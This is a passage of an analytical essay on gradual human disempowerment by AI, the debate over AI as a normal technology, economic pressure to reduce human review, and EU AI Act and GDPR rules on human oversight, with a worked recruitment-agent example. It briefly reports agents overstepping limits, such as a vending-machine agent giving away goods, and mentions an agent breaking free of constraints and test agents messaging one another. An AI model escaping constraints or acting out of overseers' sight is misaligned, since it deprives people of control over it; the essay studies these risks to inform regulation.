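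The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. If AI did all the work but governments still answered to voters, an unemployed electorate could vote itself a generous income from what the machines produced, and automation would be a windfall. The argument is alarming only if votes lose their influence over government once voters are no longer useful.

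The main evidence for this comes from rentier states, whose governments get much of their revenue from a resource such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly prosperous. They illustrate a different danger, that a government can treat its citizens generously and still give them little say.

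There are also counterexamples. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies are wary of cutting their pensions. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. No modern society has had a population whose labour was almost worthless, so the key premise remains untested. Kulveit and colleagues say the effect of dependence on human labour is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

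People could also lose influence while getting richer. In a hypothetical example, an economy grows from €100 billion to €500 billion while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 20%. Total wages rise from €60 billion to €100 billion, but the owners of the machines now receive the other 80% of income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

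Society's loss of control may not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost any realistic means of restoring their influence, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. A company that delegates its bookkeeping can take it back as long as somebody still knows how to keep books. Kulveit and colleagues describe how such knowledge could be lost. If people expect AI to take over a field, they and their employers stop investing in training for it, perhaps before the AI can do the work. Bainbridge's worry about operators who never learn to run the plant by hand would then apply to whole professions.

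In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine what goes wrong when agents from different organisations interact. They leave gradual disempowerment outside their scope, describing it as a process in which each handover "can look reasonable and remain well controlled" while the total effect is a loss of human power. They add that company risk assessments barely capture harms such as the loss of dignity in work. Leaving disempowerment out is reasonable in a guide for organisations, because no single organisation could solve the problem, but a company could follow the entire guide and still contribute to it.

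### The case that people stay in charge

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Both changed most of the economy, but over decades, and people remained in control of them.

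Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because people have to build products with better models, and organisations then have to change how they work. Electric motors hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

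Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In testing, its predictions had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a signal that is little help when the doctor hasn't yet noticed the infection. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives institutions time to adapt.

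Narayanan and Kapoor are highly sceptical of requiring a person to approve every action. They expect the person to start approving actions without scrutiny, or the product to lose to a less safe competitor. But they see this requirement as one extreme in a range of controls that also includes audits, monitoring that calls in a person only when needed, limits set in advance and automatic stops, like those on trading programs.

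They also expect control to become a large part of human work as AI takes over more mental tasks. When factories automated manual tasks, workers moved to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and checking quality. Similarly, a growing share of jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and making sure it does so. People would remain economically important because somebody has to do this work.

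Companies would have a commercial reason to employ these people, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, partly because social harm is hard to trace to a particular product. A gradual loss of influence over the economy would be even harder to trace, so social media seems closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

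Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentrated power and democratic backsliding deserve more attention than sudden catastrophes, though they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Both camps agree that having people approve every action is a poor safeguard and that AI can damage institutions slowly. They disagree mainly about whether people will keep the work of controlling AI or AI will take over that work too.

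### Replies and revisions

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, because slow early adoption is compatible with almost any later outcome. However, it does not address the more practical point that slow adoption gives institutions time to respond.

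Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. People disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 had begun to support their earlier essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. They argued that a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, they would judge impressive releases by how people end up using them.

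In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote given in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is "correct and useful unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he added that he was not especially worried about AI systems that improve themselves. This is a fair concession to people who expect a sudden leap in ability, but it does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a series of ordinary business decisions that requires no such leap.

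Jedlička (2026) disputes their argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or influence organise, strike, sue and vote for somebody else, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide into disaster without meaningful opposition. The cases in Poland, Australia and the American rental market support his objection, since courts, auditors or lawsuits forced changes in all three.

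But in those cases a court could still make a government or a company comply. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage, when automated police could suppress a protest and a strike would cost employers nothing. Jedlička's argument gives reason to think society is less likely to reach that stage, but it doesn't show that people could regain control afterwards. The outcome depends a lot on how early people object, and rising prosperity might give them little reason to.

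*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the argument's assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for people to notice a decline and correct it. If that is already untrue, the proposed remedies may depend on institutions that don't work. That would make the outlook worse, but it would also weaken the claim that AI would cause the loss of control.

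*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If the people in those teams mostly pass on what the AI produces, and the teams still win because they are faster, important work could stop reflecting human values even though people remain nominally responsible for all of it. The study stresses that deferring to AI is not harmful in itself, so counting how often people accept its suggestions would not be enough to tell whether this is happening.

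### Delegation inside an AI company and outside it

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. It also reported that a rising share of agent sessions went into managing other agents. If agents take over that work, people may have fewer jobs controlling AI than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

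Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it sells the product whose importance they measure. Overly generous ratings in both months couldn't alone explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but a change in the rater or in how staff recorded their work could explain some of it. Outsiders would need to rate a sample of the same projects to find out.

Even if the figures are right, an AI company is where one would expect delegation to happen first. Its staff know the tools especially well, much of their work is software that they can test quickly, and they can often undo mistakes. A hospital has these advantages to a lesser degree.

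The rest of the economy is moving more slowly. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with no change to the survey question, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, 6 percentage points a year, every firm would be using AI in about 13 years. But adoption rarely rises at a constant rate, and a firm may count as a user without delegating much to an agent.

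Large companies are above this average. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of electrification, in which businesses bought the technology years before they learned to profit from it.

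The evidence on speed so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view for most of the economy, though Anthropic's figures suggest that delegation can happen quickly under the right conditions. None of these numbers measures how much influence AI has. A company could use AI everywhere and leave every important decision to people, or use a single agent that in effect runs the company.

### Jobs that nobody cut

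Employment is a more direct test, because the argument begins with people losing their value as workers. An August update to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's (2026) study of young workers found no widespread displacement, but it did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Both findings can be true. If young people in the most exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by less than 0.4%. That would be hard to see in national figures, but someone looking for a first job as a programmer would find the fall very noticeable.

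Other evidence is more reassuring. Humlum and Vestergaard studied Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and reported in 2025 that chatbots had hardly affected their earnings or hours. However, the data predate today's agents. Thompson, an American journalist, notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whom many once expected AI to replace. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

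These studies cover different countries, years and groups, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. AI's effect is also hard to isolate because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom affected many of the same young workers in technology. A gap between two groups therefore does not by itself show that AI caused it.

Even if AI did cause the whole gap, no supervisor of an agent could have prevented it, and no employer asks supervisors to. Consider a company that used to hire ten graduates a year to answer customers' questions and now hires two, who supervise an agent. They check whether its answers are correct and polite. The work they review doesn't show the loss of the other eight jobs, because that loss came from a manager not advertising the posts rather than from anything the agent did.

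A manager who gives beginners' work to an agent may be making a reasonable decision. Training graduates is expensive, and they can then leave for a competitor, so each company would rather others did the training. An agent lets a company stop training people without any immediate loss, but if most companies do this, they may all be short of experienced staff ten years later. This shortage would also weaken human oversight, because some of the missing staff would have known enough to supervise agents.

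### The price of a reviewer

Employers have a financial motive to reduce human supervision. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service AI agent, compared with 20% to 25% for tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for AI models.

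The estimate deserves caution. It comes from an opinion article by Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, who doesn't name a McKinsey report or explain what counted as oversight. McKinsey advises companies on automation and MongoDB sells software for it, so both stand to gain if companies think blanket review is wasteful. The estimate also describes a single agent, so it shouldn't be treated as typical of agents in general.

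An example shows how costs can create pressure to reduce human review. Suppose a batch of customer requests costs €100, of which €72 pays for human review, €23 for tokens and €5 for everything else. If token prices fall by 90%, the batch costs €79.30 and human review's share rises to 91%, so the reviewer looks more expensive by comparison. At the original token price, a competitor that reviewed only one request in ten would pay €35.20 for the same batch.

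Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict human oversight will lose to those that give up control. McKinsey's *Banking's agentic AI opportunity* includes a scenario with about 20 agents for each person in IT and other functions, and costs 15% to 20% lower. An employee who did nothing but supervise 20 agents could give each one three minutes of attention an hour.

Like the Financial Stability Board, Pan wants banks to concentrate human review on the riskier cases, and he sensibly adds that they should check whether each review changes anything. But a bank that follows this advice will count its own risks first. In another invented example, reviewing a case costs €2, one case in 1,000 contains a serious error, and the reviewer catches half of the errors, so the bank pays €4,000 in review for each error it prevents. If an error costs the bank €3,000 and its customers another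 €5,000, the bank saves money by dropping the review, but society loses €8,000 for every €4,000 saved on review.

Whether competition removes supervision therefore depends on who pays for the errors. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that poor control is bad for business if the business bears the cost, and they recommend liability, inspections and licensing to ensure that it does. If the bank in the example had to compensate its customers in full, it would keep the reviewer. Liability is much less useful against gradual disempowerment. A court can make a bank pay for a wrongly refused loan, but when a company lawfully replaces a department with an agent that works well, there is no wrong decision to compensate anyone for.

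### Controls on the whole economy

Proposals for this kind of harm try to change the conditions under which everyone delegates. Each requires something that an individual supervisor or company can't supply:

| Proposal | How it would work | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring AI's role | Governments track AI's share of the economy, agents' unsupervised spending and how many major company decisions AI makes | Disclosure by companies, and a way to tell agents from people |
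| Separate agent markets | Agents trade with one another behind a boundary, perhaps in their own currency | Agreement among most companies and countries to respect the boundary |
| Emergency stops | Operators halt failing agents on many platforms at once | A body with the power to order a halt, and legal protection for those who carry it out |
| Taxing AI | Governments tax AI revenue or use, and support people's incomes or jobs | A tax that companies can't easily avoid, and voters who control how the money is spent |
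| Reserving decisions for people | The law bars agents from certain decisions, markets or assets | Enforcement against companies that profit from delegating anyway |

Even counting AI agents would be difficult today. Reid and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person. Technical standards for identifying agents exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. The open internet also lacks a central operator that, like a stock exchange, sees all the transactions.

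In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also think that limits have to be in place before agents act, and they want to design markets for agents before such markets emerge by accident. In one of their examples, two people's agents want the same holiday accommodation. One agent gives way and is paid in a currency meant only for agents, which it can spend on a later request. If governments limited how much of this currency anyone could exchange for ordinary money, a crash in the agents' market would do less damage outside it.

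The boundary can't be complete, since agents that never affected the human economy would be useless. It also depends on everybody's choices, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, so a few large companies could defeat it by letting their agents trade freely in ordinary money. The boundary wouldn't make the market fair either. Early studies suggest that more capable agents negotiate better deals, so people who can afford only a cheap agent might lose a little in every transaction. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions to share out resources more fairly, but somebody would have to decide what counts as fair.

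*Position* urges governments to tax AI use soon, while they still depend on their citizens enough to care about them. But a government that lives on AI taxes and pays its citizens an income resembles an oil state. Kulveit and colleagues, who also suggest taxing AI, warn that redistribution can leave people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. A fund that pays every citizen directly, under rules that a government can't easily change, might reduce this danger, but the fund would still rely on courts and elections for protection.

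Restricting what AI may own conflicts with some proposals to make agents accountable. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a legal entity for AI agents with its own assets and a human owner. It responds to the objection that this would speed up disempowerment by arguing that AI will become more important in the economy anyway. It also concedes that an owner might rationally reward a successful agent with a "salary", permission to use some of the assets for the agent's own goals. An AI system could therefore acquire resources through a series of payments that a human owner had good reason to approve.

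Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more from evading a rule the more profit it costs them, and a country that adopts limits alone may fall behind the others. They hope for stronger remedies, such as faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

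Narayanan and Kapoor would object to some of these limits because they fear that strict controls on who may develop or use powerful AI would concentrate it in a few hands, one of the dangers they take most seriously. They prefer sector-by-sector regulation and measures that help society cope with surprises. A government that doesn't know which side is right could start by collecting better data, which both sides ask for. Narayanan and Kapoor want to track how fast consequential uses of AI spread, and Kulveit and colleagues want to know who is making the decisions.

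## The EU's legal duty of human oversight

Human supervision is one of the few proposals for limiting AI's role in the whole economy that have become law, at least in the European Union. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and treats AI much like other products that can hurt people, such as lifts or toys. Its duty of human oversight requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to build the system so that people can supervise it. The deployer must then appoint people who are able to do so. Neither requirement applies before December 2027.

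### Systems the duty covers

The duty applies only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or because of its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the specific uses listed within these areas count, unless the Commission formally amends the list.

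Many of the systems in the earlier cases would fall outside the duty. A tool that helps decide who gets public support, or predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, would probably be high-risk, but coding agents, rent software and trading programs are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act also covers only systems that infer their outputs, and the European Commission points out that not every automated decision system counts as AI. Robodebt concerned welfare benefits, which are on the list, but it spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, which is simple arithmetic.

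Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt likewise conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents are AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They describe an agent that Anthropic put in charge of an office vending machine. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Running a shop is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, so Article 14, on human oversight, would not require anyone to supervise such an agent.

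### What Article 14 requires

The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

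The third paragraph requires oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The paragraph does not require a person to approve each action, so an agent that acts while someone watches can comply if watching is enough for the risk involved.

Under the fourth paragraph, the provider must supply the system in a way that gives the overseer five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". They correspond fairly well to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight:

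| The overseer must be able to | Condition it serves | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | How many anomalies the overseer has to catch |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Self-control | Whether awareness changes what the overseer does |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | What to do if the system's explanation is misleading |
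| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power | Whether the employer makes this costly |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Causal power | What a safe state is halfway through a task |

The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is the weakest. A provider could meet this requirement with an on-screen warning, and a person who knows about the bias can still click "approve" because of it. The Act doesn't address overseers' motives at all, and it doesn't stop an employer from paying them by the number of cases they clear.

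The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 4%. The real figure would be higher, because two people who study the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistake.

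EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. In these authorities' work, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The waiver is not available to other users, such as a supermarket that scans its customers' faces.

### What the deployer has to do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. OpenAI's staff had no comparable rule when they found their test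 agents exchanging messages in June 2026.

The word "support" in Article 26 may turn out to matter most. A regulator could reasonably find that the Polish clerks lacked support, because they had neither the time nor the backing to change profiles. But deployers may organise their own staff and resources as they like, and the article sets no minimum time per case.

A separate duty covers staff's general knowledge of AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), companies now have to take measures that support this knowledge but don't have to guarantee that each employee reaches a sufficient level. Deployers of high-risk systems still have to meet the more specific competence requirement.

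### New dates and missing standards

The duty was originally set to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that companies and member states objected because the technical standards for checking compliance were not ready. The Commission first proposed that the start date depend on when the standards were ready. The final law set fixed dates instead, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

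The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include Articles 14 and 26.

Authorities presume that a company following an officially recognised standard complies with the matching part of the Act. The dates are now fixed, so the duty will apply even if the standards are late. Companies would then have to work out for themselves what "effectively" means.

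The Commission's guidelines don't fill this gap yet. The draft of 19 May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers must do. Jones Day expected the draft to be finalised before the high-risk duties apply (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

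A system that was on the market before a cut-off date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption suits a fixed scoring formula better than an agent, because a company may replace an agent's underlying model several times a year. Someone will have to decide which replacements count as significant changes.

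### An agent that recruits staff

Suppose a company gets 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. Its agent acknowledges each one, extracts the facts from the CVs, ranks the applicants, invites the top 100, books their interviews and rejects the other 1,900. The Commission's draft discusses nearly all of these steps, mostly as separate systems:

| Step | As a separate system | In this agent |
|---|---|---|
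| Acknowledging an application | Exempt | Covered |
| Organising facts from CVs | Exempt | Covered |
| Scoring and ranking applicants | High-risk | Covered |
| Choosing whom to invite or reject | High-risk | Covered |
| Booking interviews | Exempt if purely logistical | Covered |

The exemptions are for systems that don't materially influence a decision, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. But the European Commission would treat linked components with a shared high-risk purpose as one system, and it explicitly mentions agents. Otherwise a provider could avoid the duty by splitting a recruitment tool into pieces that look harmless. A calendar program that the company buys separately and that plays no part in choosing candidates would remain exempt.

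Even booking interviews can affect who gets a job. If the agent gives an applicant's slot to the next person when they don't answer within a day, it filters out applicants who were travelling or ill. The scheduling tool in the Commission's example of an exempt system also records requests for sign language interpretation or extra time. An agent that ignored these requests could shut out disabled applicants without giving them a low score.

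The company can't avoid the high-risk label by adding a recruiter who approves the ranking, because under the draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. The Commission gives the example of a ranking tool whose recommendations recruiters are free to override. The tool is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

If the company bought the agent as a recruitment product, the seller is the provider and the company is the deployer. The roles are less clear if the personnel department instead gives this task to a general office agent. A seller that advertises the agent for almost any purpose, without consistently excluding uses such as hiring, may already be selling a high-risk system. If the seller did exclude hiring, the company may take on the provider's obligations by giving the agent a new purpose. A small employer could become responsible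 for Article 14's design duty because someone typed a few sentences of instructions to the agent.

The Act doesn't specify which employee should oversee the agent. An experienced recruiter would be suitable if the company lets that person reinstate applicants and halt the agent. A personnel director who never opens the program wouldn't have the necessary information, and an assistant who needs permission to change a ranking would lack the authority.

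To show compliance, the company would need at least:

- a written reason for classifying the agent as high-risk, with the provider's instructions and oversight measures
- the overseers' names, training and powers, and the working time set aside for the task
- logs of rankings, rejections, messages and overrides
- proof that it told applicants about the use of AI
- records of any suspension and of reports to the provider or the authorities

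Many firms would struggle with the first two. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, most teams have opinions about whether a system is high-risk, but few have a written, approved decision. The article also lists missing documentation of human oversight as a common gap.

### Nobody has to measure the detection rate

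Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act requires anyone to measure what share of errors an overseer notices, so a company could have complete documentation and an overseer who catches nothing. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems and state their accuracy, but these rules apply to the system rather than the overseer. A regulator could argue that nobody can call oversight effective without testing it. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives that argument some support, but the Act doesn't explicitly require such a test.

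*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' choice between checklists and experiments with real overseers. A checklist takes few resources, but oversight that doesn't work may still pass. An experiment gives regulators much more information, but it takes a lot of resources, and its result may not hold for another workplace or a later version of the system.

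In the recruitment example, the overseer will naturally read the 100 applications that the agent selected. The people it wrongly rejected are among the other 1,900, and reading all of those at five minutes each would take about four working weeks. If 38 of the 1,900, or 2%, deserved an interview, a random sample of 100 rejections would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, and would take a little over eight hours to read. If the overseer recognises only half of the mistakes they read, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 64%.

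The company wouldn't know whether its overseer recognises half the mistakes or a tenth of them. It could find out by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. The standards or the coming guidelines could include such a test without a change to the Act.

### Harm from many lawful uses

Article 14 also covers harm that may not be visible in individual decisions. Discrimination, which violates a fundamental right, may be impossible to see in a single shortlist but obvious once an employer counts who was selected across a thousand. The Commission's draft even exempts a tool that looks for bias in past hiring decisions, provided that it uses anonymised data and isn't used in current decisions.

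Counting rejections across employers is harder. Suppose an applicant writes to 20 companies, each of which invites 10% of its applicants. If the companies judge independently, the chance that none of them invites this person is about 12%. If all 20 use the same agent with the same criteria, it could be 90%. Each company still invites one applicant in ten, so an overseer there sees nothing unusual. The agent's seller could notice, because the Act requires providers to monitor how their systems perform after sale. However, it is unclear whether being rejected everywhere for the same lawful reason violates anyone's rights.

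The Act's second set of rules comes closer to the scope claim. It covers general-purpose models, which most agents run on. A model presents "systemic risk" if its capabilities are among the most advanced and it could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

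"Society as a whole" could include tenants, depositors and jobseekers, but the voluntary code that explains the rules concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. These are mostly things that a very capable model might do or help somebody do. Recommending a high rent takes no advanced capability, and RealPage did it with software that would fall far below the threshold.

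A model's developer could still test for some collective effects by running copies of its model in a simulated market, as Fish and colleagues did. But the developer wouldn't see which other models its customers' competitors use, or how much of a real market they control.

The two sets of rules cover only some broad harms. The high-risk rules can address patterns that violate people's rights within one employer or one product, and the model rules can address dangers from powerful models. Neither set covers most ordinary uses that are each lawful but together cause harm. Other EU law fills part of this gap, since competition authorities can act against landlords who coordinate, and financial regulators can set limits for a whole market.

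In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) lists systemic harm from changes in labour practices and social norms among the risks of delegating economic activity to AI. He then turns to the separate problem of whether agents reliably pursue their users' goals. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that autonomous systems create new systemic risks that need new remedies. Both works suggest that supervising each deployer separately won't be enough.

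### When a score is already the decision

Before the AI Act set rules on whether people can supervise a system, European law already dealt with whether a person took part in a decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

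An organisation could try to escape Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and argued that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated it.

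The court's test is how much a profile influences the decision, rather than who signs it. Polish clerks who changed fewer than 4% of profiles surely drew strongly on them under that test. The court set no threshold, so it is hard to say how the test would apply if the clerks had changed 30%.

In the recruitment example, the 1,900 rejections are automated decisions if nobody looks at them, even if a recruiter reads the shortlist carefully. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. The company would therefore need to qualify for one of the exceptions or have a person really consider the rejections.

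Other places draw the line differently:

| Rule | What it asks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did a serious decision rest solely on automated processing? | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK data protection law | Was there "meaningful human involvement"? | If not, the person gets safeguards, including human intervention |
| California's 2026 law on dismissals | Did AI alone decide to fire someone? | The employer may not leave the decision to AI |
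| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Where should people approve an agent's actions? | Nothing binding, as the framework is voluntary |

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This puts into legislation what the SCHUFA court had to infer, and it means organisations can't avoid the rules by having someone sign off on decisions without meaningful involvement. But the Act also allows more fully automated decisions than before, as long as people can find out about them, object and get a human to intervene. The strictest limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

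California's law is narrower because it protects only people who already have a job, not applicants whom an agent rejects. The effect of a ban on decisions by AI "alone" also depends on how much a manager has to do before the decision no longer counts as the AI's alone. If reading a one-line summary and pressing a button is enough, the ban will change very little.

Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, is the only one of the four written for agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance and to require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends auditing whether human oversight still works over time. Such audits are closer to measuring a detection rate than anything in Article 14, but a company can ignore the recommendation without penalty.

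### Do these duties suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems meant to work largely without people. They say the Act implicitly relies on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. All of these assumptions are less reliable for agents. The recruitment agent might start using a new search tool in March and receive a new model in June, and the employer may know little about either change.

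Reed and colleagues write that regulation holds companies responsible for what their staff can foresee and control. But an AI agent chooses its own way to a goal, so its errors are hard to predict, and checking afterwards does little to manage the risk. Kolt adds that monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of keeping a human agent honest, might not work on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

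The abilities to override and to stop look especially doubtful. The argument against relying on them goes roughly like this:

1. Article 14 requires that a person can reverse the system's output and bring the system to a halt.
2. Stopping an agent prevents only the harm that it has not yet done, and reversal works only on effects that somebody can undo.
3. An agent can finish many actions, some of them through other companies' services, before anyone notices a problem.
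4. The stop button and the override can therefore both work as designed and still prevent little of the harm.

If the recruiter stops the agent after it has sent 1,200 rejections, the company can apologise and reopen those applications, but some applicants may have accepted other jobs by then. Stopping halfway can also leave 700 people with no reply and nobody sure which interviews are confirmed. Knight Capital's staff had full power over their trading program, but their attempt to fix it made the losses worse. Reed and colleagues also mention that an agent might break free of constraints that block its goal, and cite the Hugging Face attack.

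Part of this objection concerns bad design more than the law. Article 14 requires oversight that matches a system's autonomy, and the recruitment agent's provider could hold every rejection for two days so that a recruiter could reverse a mistake before any applicant heard of it. A regulator might well decide that an agent which sends irreversible messages immediately can't be overseen effectively. This reading helps much less where speed is the purpose of the system, or where an agent evades its limits.

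Another defence of human oversight is that a named overseer answers for the decision and hears appeals, even if overseers will miss most errors. Article 26 helps by requiring the company to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and the Act gives people a right to an explanation of many decisions that rely on one.

The defence of a named overseer as a route of appeal has merit, but the law supports it unevenly. The AI Act doesn't give an applicant the right to have the overseer reconsider a decision. That right comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to solely automated decisions. An applicant whom a recruiter rejects after a real but mistaken review may therefore have a weaker right to contest the result than one rejected without any human review. If named overseers are meant to allow appeals, it would make more sense to give both applicants the same right.

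The overseer may also end up taking the blame, which is part of Green's objection to oversight policies. The AI Act reduces this risk somewhat by putting its duties on companies rather than on the individual overseer. Reed and colleagues would go further and divide responsibility among everyone in the supply chain according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented, with the company that uses the agent still primarily responsible. A recruiter who missed a biased ranking would then not have to answer for a flaw the developer knew about and didn't disclose.

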